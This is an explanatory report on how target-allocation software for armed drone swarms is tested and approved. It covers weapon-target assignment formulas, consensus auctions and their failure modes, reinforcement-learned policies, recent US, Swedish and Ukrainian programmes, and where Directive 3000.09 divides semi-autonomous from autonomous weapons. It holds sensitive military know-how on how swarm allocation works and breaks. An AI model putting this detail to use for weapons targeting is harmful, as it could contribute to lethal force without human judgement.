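# Testing and approving target-allocation software for military drone swarms before it is fielded

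## Drone swarms, target allocation and the steps before fielding

A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide work among themselves, without a pilot for each. If the drones carry weapons, target-allocation software assigns them to targets and reassigns them when a drone crashes or new information comes in. Armed forces want this software largely to save manpower. A typical small attack drone needs a person steering it through its camera, so a hundred drones need a hundred pilots, whereas a swarm might need one operator.

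Target-allocation software can assign targets to drones faster than a person can check the assignments one by one, and it may do so in places its developers never visited. A force therefore has to test the software and have an official approve it before issuing it to units. How far the testing can support the approval depends on exactly what the software does, which is easiest to see in a single mission.

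### One mission, function by function

Suppose a commander sends eight drones to stop a column of armoured vehicles on a road. The drones' cameras first pick up twelve objects (detecting). Onboard software gives each object a label and a degree of confidence, such as "probably a tank" or "possibly a truck" (classifying). A person, or in some designs the software, then chooses which of the twelve to attack, in this case five tanks (selecting). The next step is to divide the eight drones among the five tanks (allocating). Some tanks may get two drones, or the swarm may hold three drones back in case the first strikes miss. The drones fly to their targets and strike (engaging), and the remaining cameras show what is left (assessing the result).

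The allocation software takes two lists as input, one of targets, with their positions, labels and perhaps priorities, and one of drones, with their positions, remaining battery and type of warhead. The commander may add limits, such as an area to avoid or a time at which all the strikes must land. The software cannot observe the targets itself, so its assignments depend on the functions that filled the lists. If the classifier labels a bus as a tank and nobody catches the mistake at selection, the software will assign a drone to the bus, and the assignment will satisfy every rule its developers wrote. If two drones report the same tank from different angles and the software fails to match the reports, the tank will appear on the list twice.

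Errors also come back from the far end. A tank that the assessment wrongly marks as destroyed drops off the list, and one that it wrongly marks as intact draws another drone. A test that supplies accurate lists therefore leaves out a good deal of what can go wrong. (Whether dividing targets can itself amount to selecting them is a legal question, and a later section takes it up.)

Real demonstrations rarely exercise the whole chain. Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Evolves From Military Platforms To Missions* describes one that the American defence company Anduril staged for journalists in Texas in 2024. Four jet-powered drones took off and formed a defensive patrol. A test operator then added a simulated Chinese J-35 fighter to the drones' shared digital picture and ordered drone No. 3 to intercept it. The other three adjusted their flight paths to fill the gap. Drone No. 3 found the simulated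 fighter and, once the operator gave permission, shot it down.

In this test, the operator chose which drone to send and also supplied the target, because the test jets could not sense their surroundings. The software only redistributed patrol positions among the other three drones. The journalists asked what would happen if the drones lost contact with each other, or if the J-35 shot down the first interceptor. Anduril answered that every such scenario needed further software development. A swarm most needs to reallocate its targets in these situations.

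### Displays, swarms and where the dividing happens

When a swarm loses a drone, the others detect the loss and divide its work among themselves. Drone light shows, which people often mistake for swarms, cannot do this. They rely on pre-programmed routes and centralised control, as TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* points out, and would not work against an enemy. A drone that drops out of a show leaves a hole in the picture because no other drone has instructions to fill it.

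Some companies work on both. Swarm Defense, a Detroit firm that grew out of a drone-show business, was one of 25 firms the Pentagon picked in February 2026 to compete in a $1.1 billion programme for attack drones. It claims that its software lets one operator control thousands of drones without collisions (Swarm Defense, 2026). If so, that is a real accomplishment, but avoiding collisions is a different problem from allocating targets. A fleet can avoid every collision and still send four drones to one tank and none to another.

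Target allocation can be central or distributed. In a central design, one computer, on the ground or on a lead drone, collects all the information, divides the targets among the drones and sends each its orders. Testers can inspect one set of inputs and one answer, but the swarm depends on that computer and its radio links. In a distributed design, each drone works out its own share and exchanges messages with its neighbours, so the swarm can lose any member and carry on. But drones that have received different messages may reach different conclusions. Two may then attack the same tank while each has the next tank recorded as another drone's target. Testers therefore have to consider what information every drone had, and when.

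### Five terms for what comes before use

One rule is enough to illustrate the vocabulary of military testing. Suppose the specification for the eight-drone swarm (the written statement of what the software must and must not do) requires the software to give a drone's target to another drone if the first falls silent for five seconds.

Verification is checking that the software meets its specification. Engineers read the code, or run it through thousands of simulated losses, to confirm that it always hands over a target after five seconds without contact. Validation is checking that the software does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. It may show that the five-second rule is a poor one. For example, a drone might fly behind a ridge, lose its radio link for eight seconds, and carry on towards its tank. By then the software would have sent a second drone after the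 same tank, wasting a drone even though the code met its specification.

Developers and the military programme office carry out developmental testing in controlled conditions while they are still building the system. They might switch off one drone's radio over a test range, time the handover, and correct the code if the handover is late. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use a nearly final version of the system on realistic missions. This would probably reveal the trouble with the ridge, but only if the test range has one. Fielding is issuing the system to units for operational use, and from then on the five-second rule applies on any terrain where the unit is sent to fight.

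Verification and validation are questions about the software, and developmental and operational testing can each help answer both. A demonstration shows that something can work, sometimes only once and following a script, and need not be part of verification, validation or either kind of testing. Most of what the public knows about armed swarms comes from demonstrations.

### Armed swarms by late 2026

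The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, runs several of the best-documented programmes. In January 2026 it announced Swarm Forge, which it describes as a "competitive mechanism" for finding, testing and scaling new ways of fighting with and against AI. A preview had taken place on 8 January at Camp Blanding, a military base in Florida. According to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026), troops launched four small drones, some with plastic explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks, and a lead drone guided the other three. A defence official called it the first "kinetic" swarm on American soil, meaning the first with live weapons. When asked, the official did not specify whether or how the drones had used AI.

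Auterion (2026), a company that supplied software for the event, announced that the test had proved swarm tactics to be "operational, not theoretical". Three hits on inflatable tanks at a training base are weak evidence for that claim. By the company's own account, the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes, while the software handled navigation, formation, collision avoidance and the final approach, so a person did the allocating. A person also did the allocating in a later Auterion test on a Maryland farm, which RTVI, a Russian-language outlet, summarised from a Bloomberg report. The operator assigned each of five quadcopters its own part of a tank about 200 metres away, and they then flew at it carrying chalk instead of explosives.

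Swarm Forge is meant to go further. Its solicitation to industry, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm 'crucible'* (2026), asks for at least four drones in the air at once, control software from more than one vendor, and AI agents that assign roles among the machines. It also asks for decentralised control, which the leader-and-followers arrangement at Camp Blanding does not seem to have been. Operators should hardly need to intervene, though the swarm is to remain under "meaningful human command". The Pentagon also wants "in-field learning", which matters a good deal for testing because it would let the system adjust its confidence thresholds and target types during a mission. The list that reaches the allocation software could then mean something different from what it meant during testing. The programme aims to deliver "validated swarm packages", from aircraft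 and coordination logic to tactics, ready to pass to units in 90 days or less.

The programme's summer event, Crucible 2, was due at Camp Blanding from 22 to 26 June. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reported beforehand that the Pentagon had chosen 25 companies from 133 submissions, some to demonstrate and others only to observe. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how they performed. Lockheed Martin, a competitor, claims that its swarm software successfully showed both offensive and defensive capabilities there, but this is the company's own assessment. RTVI mentions a further round for Auterion in September. Camp Blanding hosted an exercise from 26 September to 2 October, but ExecutiveGov's *Florida National Guard Tests UAS, C2 at Drone Crucible 26.3* describes work on sharing position reports and video between units, and it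 is unclear whether this was the same round.

A separate prize competition covers how commanders give orders to the system. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offered up to $100 million for software that turns voice, text or touch into instructions for a fleet of unmanned vehicles. The unit is the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, and its partners are the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a body under Special Operations Command. Companies go through increasingly difficult rounds and drop out when they fail one. According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, the competition was to last six months, and its later phases were to include target acquisition and engagement.

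There is some dispute about how much of this work a language model should do. Two of OpenAI's partner companies included its model in their bids for the Pentagon's drone swarm competition. People familiar with the competition told Bloomberg that the model would only translate spoken commands and would have no part in targeting (*OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition*, Los Angeles Times, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg). In one of those bids, another firm, Noda AI, supplies the software that controls the drones, and that software would presumably also allocate targets. But the translation still affects the allocation. An order to leave the trucks and attack the tanks first becomes a list of targets with priorities, and if the model gets the order wrong, the allocation software will act on the error as if the commander had ordered it.

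The competition has run past its scheduled six months. On 19 November 2026, the department announced that the programme had advanced and that it would publish the results on completion (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that evaluators test each entry live and consider whether it reduces the operator's workload and can integrate different vehicles. An entry could do both well and still allocate targets badly.

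The programme closest to an actual weapon involves LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that costs about $35,000 and is based on the Iranian Shahed-136. US forces first used it in combat in the opening strikes of the operation against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, according to 45eNord.ca's *Le clone de drone Kamikaze Shahed-136 de l'armée américaine obtient la capacité* (2026). The Pentagon chose the swarming software only after those strikes, so they provide no evidence about it. In May, Shield AI (2026) announced that the Pentagon had selected its Hivemind software to let groups of LUCAS drones coordinate and adapt in flight, and that one operator would command a swarm in a demonstration in the autumn. The company says humans remain in control of strike decisions. In Defense Daily's *Shield AI’s AI Pilot Software Selected To Provide Collaborative Autonomy*, a Pentagon official said more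 cautiously that the department had taken "the initial step to integrate and assess" the software. No result of the demonstration appears to have become public by mid-November.

Shield AI's president, Brandon Tseng, says that with the company's AI pilots, ten in ten attack drones now hit their targets in Ukraine, up from one in ten. Even if accurate, that figure measures hits on targets, not whether a group of drones divides its targets sensibly. The company also says that in tests in Oklahoma, Hivemind reassigned targets between drones in mid-air without human intervention, while a larger drone relayed messages past jamming. This is the only American demonstration described here in which software reportedly moved targets from one drone to another. The account is the developer's own, and RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* repeats it from another outlet.

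Other countries have also tested or used swarms outside the laboratory. Israel reportedly used one against Hamas in Gaza in 2021. Dstl, the British government's defence research laboratory, says the army has spent eight weeks experimenting with a test swarm of eight drones, and gives reconnaissance as an example of an intended task. TechRadar's judgement that swarming is not yet a dependable battlefield capability still seems fair.

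An official deciding whether units should receive LUCAS drones with Hivemind on board could learn from the public record that one person can direct several drones at several targets on a friendly range. The record contains very little about what the software does when two of eight drones disappear behind a ridge, or when the enemy has watched the previous week's attack and prepared for the next. The open questions are what the official would need to know before signing, and how much of that anyone can find out before the swarm is used in war.

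## How allocation algorithms divide targets among drones

If two of a swarm's eight drones disappear, the swarm's response depends largely on how its software divides targets. Military researchers have studied how to divide targets among weapons since the 1950s, and they call this the weapon-target assignment problem.

### The weapon-target assignment problem

Planners first give each target a value and estimate each drone's chance of destroying it. A target survives only if every drone sent to it fails, so its chance of survival is the product of those drones' chances of failure. Multiplying that chance by the target's value, and adding up the results for all the targets, gives the value that will survive the attack on average. The best division makes this total as small as possible:

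minimise Σⱼ wⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here wⱼ is the value of target j, pᵢⱼ is the chance that drone i destroys it, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if drone i goes to target j and 0 otherwise. Each drone may go to at most one target. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for every weapon used, so that the software holds a drone back when another strike would achieve too little.

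Suppose a test range has two dummy targets, A worth 10 points and B worth 6, and three drones, each with a 0.5 chance of destroying the target it attacks. If all three attack, there are four ways to divide the drones between the targets.

| Drones to A | Drones to B | Value of A surviving | Value of B surviving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.25 | 6 | 7.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
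| 0 | 3 | 10 | 0.75 | 10.75 |

The best division sends two drones to A and one to B. A third drone sent to A would remove only 1.25 points, because the other two will probably have destroyed A already, while one sent to B would remove 3.

Multiplying the chances is only right if the drones succeed or fail independently, which *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) assumes in its version of the formula. Real drones share software, radio frequencies and weather. If smoke at A blinds either both drones or neither, the second drone adds nothing, and the "best" division leaves 8 points instead of 5.5. Testers who check the arithmetic but accept the 0.5 without question would miss this.

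With three drones, a person can check every division on paper. Eight drones and five tanks allow 390,625 divisions if every drone attacks, which a computer can search easily, but fifty drones and twenty targets allow more than 10^65. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody has found a method that solves every case exactly without the computing time growing unmanageably as the cases get bigger, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Exact methods can avoid searching most of the divisions, but Mammadov and colleagues still consider them impractical for large real-world problems. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) puts the time typically available at a few seconds.

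Most software is therefore designed to find a good division rather than the best one. An old shortcut is to assign drones one at a time, each to the target where it removes the most value. On the test range this sends the drones to A, B and A again, which is the best division. With drones of different types, the shortcut can miss the best division. In a large swarm testers may not notice, because they don't know the best division either. They can run an exhaustive search on small cases, but on large ones they can only compare algorithms with each other or with a mathematical bound.

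### Correct software, bad division

Drones can each follow their rule correctly and still end up with one of the worse divisions in the table. Suppose drone 3 is out of radio range of drone 1 and relies on drone 2 for information. Drones 1 and 2 have taken A, and drone 2 reports this in a single message. If the message arrives, drone 3 compares the 1.25 points it could remove at A with the 3 it could remove at B, and goes to B. If the message is lost, drone 3 has no record of a drone at either target, so it compares 5 with 3 and goes to A. All three drones are then assigned to A, which is the division that leaves 7.25 points.

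Drone 3 would still have chosen B if it had learned of only one of the other drones, because a second drone at A removes 2.5 points, which is less than 3. So if drones 1 and 2 had reported separately, a tester who blocked only one report would have seen nothing wrong.

A modest error in B's value does no harm, because the best division on the range stays the same for any value between 2.5 and 10. But a wrong label can make the optimal division completely unacceptable. Suppose A is a mock ambulance that the classifier has labelled as a missile launcher worth 10. The software will send two drones to it, with a 75 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. As with the bus labelled as a tank, the fault lies outside the allocation code.

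Position errors are easier to handle. Sun and Escamilla (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Task Allocation for Distributed Autonomous Robots*, simulated flying robots whose positions were known only approximately. Their method runs an ordinary allocation algorithm on several positions spread around each estimate and combines the results. The resulting assignment's cost, the quantity the algorithm minimises, was 30 per cent lower than that of an assignment that ignored the uncertainty, though this figure comes from a single simulated set-up. The method also gives a measure of confidence in each assignment, which testers could use to find situations where a small position error changes which drone goes to which target. It would not have helped in the ambulance example, because the ambulance's position was correct.

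### Auctions without an auctioneer

Many distributed swarms use an auction to agree on which drone takes which target. The usual model is the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced for fleets of autonomous vehicles.

Each drone starts the auction by calculating how much each target would add to its own score, which might depend on the target's value and distance. This amount is its bid for the target. The drone considers only targets where its bid beats the highest bid it has on record, and adds the one with its largest bid to an ordered list called a "bundle". It then recalculates its bids with that target on the list, and continues until the list is full or it cannot outbid anyone. A one-way attack drone has room for only one target, so for these drones the method reduces to the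 simpler consensus-based auction algorithm.

Each drone then sends its neighbours the highest bid it has on record for each target and the name of the drone that made it. The neighbours pass this on, so a bid can cross the swarm in several hops.

Next, the drones resolve conflicts. The highest bid wins, and a fixed rule settles ties. A drone that finds a higher bid for one of its targets removes that target from its list, along with every target it added later, because it calculated those later bids assuming it would keep the lost one. It then bids again. The auction has converged when nothing changes. At that point, all the drones have the same record of which drone has which target, and no target is assigned to more than one drone.

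In a simple example, two drones bid on two new targets, C and D, and each drone has room for one target. Drone 1 scores C at 10 and D at 9, while drone 2 scores C at 9 and D at 1. Both bid for C. After they exchange bids, drone 2 gives up C because drone 1's bid is higher, and takes D, for a combined score of 11. If drone 1 had taken D and left C to drone 2, the combined score would have been 18. The auction does not produce this allocation because its rules never make a drone give up a target for which it is the highest bidder.

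Choi and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, these auctions always converge on a conflict-free assignment with a guaranteed minimum score. *Tracking mulitple targets with multiple radars using Distributed Auctions* (2023) explains that the bundle algorithm achieves at least half the best possible score. In the example, it scores 11 points, or 61 per cent of the best possible 18. More extreme numbers would bring the share closer to 50 per cent, but never below it.

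A guarantee of at least half the best score is weak for a weapon. On the test range, the best division destroys 10.5 points of value on average, so the guarantee allows any division that destroys at least 5.25. The worst division in the table, sending all three drones to B, destroys exactly 5.25. An auction would be unlikely to choose it, but an official who knew only about the guarantee could not rule it out.

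Auctions usually do better than their guarantee, though they can still do much worse than the best known methods. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) tested a method in which robots bid for whole groups of neighbouring tasks. At the median, this method came more than ten percentage points closer to the shortest possible total travel than the bundle algorithm.

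### What the guarantee assumes

The proofs assume diminishing returns, meaning that a target never becomes more valuable to a drone because of other targets already on its list. This assumption fails when two targets are only worth attacking together. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) describes satellites whose scores did not always show diminishing returns. The designers adjusted the bids so that the satellites could still reach agreement through the auction, but the adjusted bids differ from the score the designers wanted to maximise.

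The radio network also has to stay connected and unchanged during the auction, and the drones have to exchange their records in synchronized rounds. *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025) restates these conditions for a version of the auction with fewer broadcasts. When they hold, the auction converges within N × D rounds, where N is the number of assignments and D is the largest number of hops between any two drones. For eight one-way drones and five tanks, that is at most 5 rounds if every drone can reach every other directly, and 35 if the drones are strung out in a line. If the line loses a middle drone in round 12, the network splits and the limit no longer applies.

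Choi and colleagues showed that the drones can find a conflict-free assignment even if their pictures of the situation differ, because they only have to agree on the bids. Inaccurate information can still make the assignment worse. For example, a drone that is wrong about its position can win a target it cannot reach, and the others will respect its claim. The drones also treat every bid as genuine, which an opponent who can send false messages could exploit (a later section deals with this).

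The assumption least suited to weapons is that each target needs only one drone. On the test range, an auction of this kind would send one drone to A and one to B and leave the third idle, with 8 points surviving. One remedy is a second auction. *Tracking mulitple targets with multiple radars using Distributed Auctions* does this for radars, first choosing a main radar for each target and then an optional second one. On the range, a second auction would send the spare drone to A and reduce the total to 5.5, but it would require more messages. Messaging may be a problem even with one auction, since *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) describes the exchange phase as a potential bottleneck for large swarms and weak radio links.

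### Saving messages, and losing them

Mammadov and colleagues, two of whom work for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, published a method in November 2026 that addresses both problems. In each round, every drone lists the changes to its own assignment that would lower the total, with the size of each reduction. The drones share these lists and merge them into one, ranked from largest reduction to smallest. They accept the first change, delete all others that involve the same drone or affect the same targets, and repeat with the changes that remain. Each target contributes a separate term to the total, so changes that affect different targets cannot interfere with each other. Mammadov and colleagues prove that the reductions from such changes add up, so the drones can safely accept several in one round.

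On the test range, all three drones would list 5 points for A and 3 for B. If ties go to the lowest number, drone 1 gets A and drone 2 gets B. In the next round, drone 3 lists 2.5 for A and 1.5 for B, and gets A. No single change can improve on 5.5, so the process stops. In harder cases, the process may stop too early because it doesn't test swaps between two drones.

Mammadov and colleagues generated 100 random problems with up to 30 targets and up to 15 platforms, each carrying up to 10 weapons. They compared their method over up to six rounds with the simple auction algorithm and GRAPE, a game-theory method that they describe as accepting changes from one platform per round. In most cases, the other two methods took three to six rounds to come close to the result the new method reached in one. In another 100 problems, small enough for exhaustive search, the new method's median result nearly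 matched the optimum after one or two rounds. It also did better than the other two when they varied the numbers of targets, platforms and weapons one at a time.

The comparison somewhat favors the method because the auction algorithm could send only one weapon to each target, a handicap the paper acknowledges. It also counts rounds without accounting for message length, and in the largest problems the merged list could hold up to 4,500 proposals.

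The bigger worry for a swarm under attack is that each platform waits for the lists of all the others before it accepts anything. If one is shot down before it sends its list, the rest could wait forever. It is also unclear how a platform would determine that it had every list, since the design assumes that platforms have no count of the others. A fielded version would presumably need a time limit. Once it expired, some platforms might hold lists that others had missed, and they could settle on different divisions of the targets, much like drone 3 on the range. The published tests do not cover this.

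Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, tested what happens when messages get lost. They simulated four robots that had to visit ten targets on a grid, using six allocation methods. Communication was perfect in one test condition, while in 24 others messages were lost at random, in bursts or because of distance. The main study consisted of 112,500 simulated missions. A robot that missed the message that another had already visited a target could visit it too. With one-way attack drones, this would mean losing a second drone on a target that had already been destroyed.

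In a separate test, the robots stood still and only had to agree on a plan that covered every target exactly once and then did not change. As communication got worse, three of the five methods began to fail, including a version of the bundle algorithm built for drones that do not synchronize their messages. Even when every message arrived, all five methods settled on a stable plan in only 68 of 100 layouts.

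Two methods succeeded in every condition with ten targets, but the test favored one of them. In that method, each robot works out the whole assignment for itself from a list of robots and targets, without sending bids. Every robot in the test received an identical list at the start, so lost messages could not hurt the method's performance. Real drones build up their lists in flight, and if one of them spots a tank that the others have not seen, they may work out different assignments. The test does not show how well the method copes when reports of sightings are lost.

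*Dynamic and Distributed Optimization for the Allocation of Aerial Swarm Vehicles* (Hughes, Larkin and colleagues, 2022), from the US Military Academy, also describes a method that does not use an auction. Each drone solves its own part of the problem and adjusts its answer until it agrees with the rest. In a calculation with three drones and ten waypoints, the drones reached the same answer as a central computer. However, each waypoint takes only one drone, and matching drones to waypoints one to one is a much easier problem, which established methods solve exactly and quickly. The drones keep recalculating during the flight to adapt when one drops out, but the method relies on the failing drone to announce its own departure, which a drone that has just been shot down cannot do.

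### Policies learned by trial and error

Engineers write the rule for dividing the targets in all these methods, but with reinforcement learning the software learns one. It tries allocations in a simulator, receives a reward for each outcome and adjusts a neural network so that choices with higher total rewards become more likely. The trained network, known as a policy, takes the current situation as input and produces an assignment.

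*Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) surveys such methods and describes them as a viable approach to complex, changing and uncertain problems, especially those with too many possible situations for older techniques. In one system it covers, software agents learned to ask their neighbours for help with a task and to prepare for tasks still to come. Such methods appeal for drone swarms because a policy could learn things that the textbook formula leaves out. If the simulator includes hills that block radio signals, training might lead the swarm to hold a drone in reserve near a ridge without anyone writing a rule for it. Most of the computing also happens before the mission, so a trained policy can respond quickly.

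The proofs do not apply to a trained policy. Training alone does not guarantee that the drones will achieve at least half the best possible score, agree with one another, or even assign only one drone to each target. The policy is also limited by the quality of the simulator and the reward used in training. If the reward counts hits but not wasted drones, it does not discourage sending four drones to one tank.

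The guarantee of half the best score was weak, so losing it matters less than losing the ability to calculate where the software's answer will change. With the textbook formula, an engineer can calculate that two drones should go to A for any value of B between 2.5 and 10. Someone testing a learned policy usually has to try one value after another and assume that nothing unexpected happens in between. That is manageable with two targets and one changing value, but in a real mission dozens of positions, labels, battery levels and radio links all change at once.

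A designer can also combine the two approaches by using a learned network to supply the scores for a conventional auction. If the scores meet the auction's conditions, or the designer adjusts the bids so that they do, the drones will still agree on which drone attacks which target. But any guarantee about the quality of the division applies only to quality as measured by the network's scores. If the network has learned to overrate A, the auction will send too many drones there.

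## When allocating targets counts as selecting them

The algorithms in the previous section all divide up a list of targets. Under US policy, who chose those targets matters more than how the software divides them. A swarm that only shares out targets can count as a semi-autonomous weapon system if an operator chose every target. It then does not need senior review, in which top defence officials approve a weapon before development and again before fielding. If the software chose the targets, the swarm is an autonomous weapon system and needs the review unless it has an exemption.

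Calling a weapon autonomous or semi-autonomous does not make it illegal. According to an article in Lawfare, the policy only determines which weapons need extra scrutiny, though many people, even inside the Pentagon, believe it bans some. Semi-autonomous weapons also need testing and a legal review. But developers whose software only "allocates" targets avoid two rounds of approval at the top of the department, so they have a reason to apply that word broadly.

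### What the two definitions turn on

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

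The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that both definitions depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on how advanced the technology is. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that could find and attack radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s, is arguably autonomous, according to Noah Tan in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026). A swarm running the newest allocation algorithm, however, may be only semi-autonomous.

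Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, asked in an article by the Future of Life Institute whether "select" means "detect" or something more. The directive's glossary partly answers her question by defining target selection as identifying a target or a specific group of targets "for engagement", so spotting a tank is not the same as selecting it.

It is harder to say who selects the target when the software proposes it and a person approves it. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026) describes a test in Wales in which eight drones picked their own targets and a human only gave the go-ahead to strike. The directive allows semi-autonomous weapons to automate "cuing potential targets to operators" if the operator keeps control over the decision to select. By that standard, the British swarm could be semi-autonomous if the person considers each target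 instead of approving whatever appears on the screen, but the definitions contain no test for whether the person does so.

One definition also depends on what a weapon "can" do and the other on what it is "intended" to do, so a swarm that can choose targets, but whose operators always choose for it, seems to meet both. The directive requires senior review for weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, but it is less clear about an ability that nobody intends to use. Tan gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* criticises the American definitions because many existing weapons fit more than one of them, depending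 on the mode. In a swarm, the difference between two modes could be a single setting that controls whether the software may add targets to the list.

### Marked vehicles, and parts of one vehicle

In the simplest case, the mission with eight drones and five tanks, the operator marks the five tanks on a screen and the swarm divides them among the drones. The definitions support calling this swarm semi-autonomous, because the operator has selected five individual targets and the directive expressly lets such weapons automate "prioritizing selected targets" and the "timing of when to fire".

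If the drones attack only the vehicles that the operator marked, there is little dispute that the operator selected the targets. But the software stores a mark as a position and a label, and tanks move. If a marked tank drives behind a barn and a tractor comes out on the other side, the software has to work out whether the two are the same object. If the swarm attacked the tractor, which no operator chose, it would still be correctly classed as semi-autonomous, because that definition depends on what the weapon is intended to do. Under the directive, the attack would be an "unintended engagement".

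Auterion's demonstration on the Maryland farm is even easier to classify, because the operator chose the tank and assigned each drone a part of it to aim at. The software kept each drone on its aiming point, and the directive lists this kind of terminal guidance among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon.

The product's classification is still unsettled. According to RTVI, Auterion's system can also detect and choose targets itself. The company's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says a person must currently confirm any target the AI chooses, though a system without that step is technically possible. A version without human confirmation would be autonomous, even if it used the same drones and flew the same final approach.

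### "Any tank in this valley"

In the third case, the operator draws an area on a map and names a type of target. The definitions support classifying the swarm as autonomous in this case. The directive describes a specific target group as a "discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. It expressly excludes a general class of targets or a specific type, such as one model of tank. The operator chooses where the swarm will attack and what type of target, but the software identifies each tank.

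Something similar may already have happened in Ukraine. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, claims that ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck them without human input in the final decision (discussed in Small Wars Journal, 2026). The Ukrainian government has not confirmed this.

The dispute is over whether a boundary on a map can turn a type of target into a specific group. If a reconnaissance drone is watching a field that contains five tanks and nothing else, "any tank in this field" and "those five tanks" amount to the same order. The directive also accepts some missiles that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided their users rely on tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will have only the selected targets in view. An order covering one small, closely watched field could perhaps qualify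 by analogy. The analogy weakens as the area grows and the operator's picture of it gets older, because vehicles the operator never saw can drive in. The directive gives no size or time limit beyond which the analogy fails.

Tan considers such a case, in which a brigade sends a swarm against a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. At launch the formation seems to be a specific target group, but by the time the swarm arrives the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan doubts that the swarm is then permitted to hunt for individual tanks, even inside the area it was sent to search, because this would arguably break the link to the human judgement behind the original order. He is also unsure whether the commander who approved the attack would be responsible if the swarm's attack violated the laws of war.

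A group of tanks can scatter quickly. A tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so by then the group could be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometres, along with tanks that never belonged to it. Treating the tanks the commander selected as still selected wherever they go helps only if the swarm can tell them from the others. It probably cannot distinguish two tanks of the same model unless a sensor has tracked the right one the whole time.

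### The Swedish test

In September 2026 several outlets reported a Swedish test under headlines such as *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026). The test, held in January, used a low-cost attack drone from BAE Systems Bofors and software from the startup Scaleout Systems. It involved only one drone, so there was nothing to allocate, but it shows how much a person can decide in advance while the drone still "picks" its target.

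According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone spent about 200 seconds on reconnaissance, located possible targets and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, then flew there and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds and needed no communications, while a pilot stood by in case something went wrong. The drone relied on a map drawn by a human, and people had set its parameters to engage an armoured engineering vehicle. People seem to have set the ranking too, since TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* says the drone gives priority to the most valuable target in the mission plan.

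The US directive does not bind Sweden, but under its definitions this drone would probably count as autonomous. "An armoured engineering vehicle" is a type of target, and a zone drawn by a human does not obviously make it a group. The pilot's presence would make the drone an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon, which is still autonomous. The directive exempts some supervised weapons from senior review, but only those that defend installations, crewed platforms or other vehicles against attack, so a drone sent out to find and bomb a vehicle would not qualify.

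The other reading can be defended if the organisers knew that the zone contained exactly one armoured engineering vehicle, because they would then have selected that vehicle by naming its type. On a test range, where the staff have placed every object themselves, the flight would be the same under either reading. It would differ only on a battlefield where a second engineering vehicle had parked nearby without the operator's knowledge.

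### A new object after a loss

Allocation can most easily become selection when a swarm reallocates targets after losing drones. Suppose two of the eight drones crash. If the remaining six divide the same five tanks among themselves, the operator has still selected every target and the swarm remains semi-autonomous. In Shield AI's account of its Oklahoma tests, Hivemind reassigned targets from one drone to another. That would also be semi-autonomous if an operator had selected all the targets beforehand.

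While the six drones are regrouping, one of their cameras may pick up a sixth vehicle, and the software may send a drone to attack it. If the operator had marked five individual tanks, the software has identified a new target for engagement, and a swarm designed to do this is autonomous. If the operator had selected "that column" as a group and the sixth vehicle was already in it, hidden behind the fifth, the vehicle arguably belongs to the selected group. Its membership is more doubtful if it joined the column from a side road after the operator's decision, because the directive does not specify whether a group's membership is fixed at the moment of selection.

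In all these cases, the allocation algorithm assigns drones to whatever is on the list. An official who examined only that code could not tell which class the swarm belonged to, and would have to find out what else in the system can write to the list.

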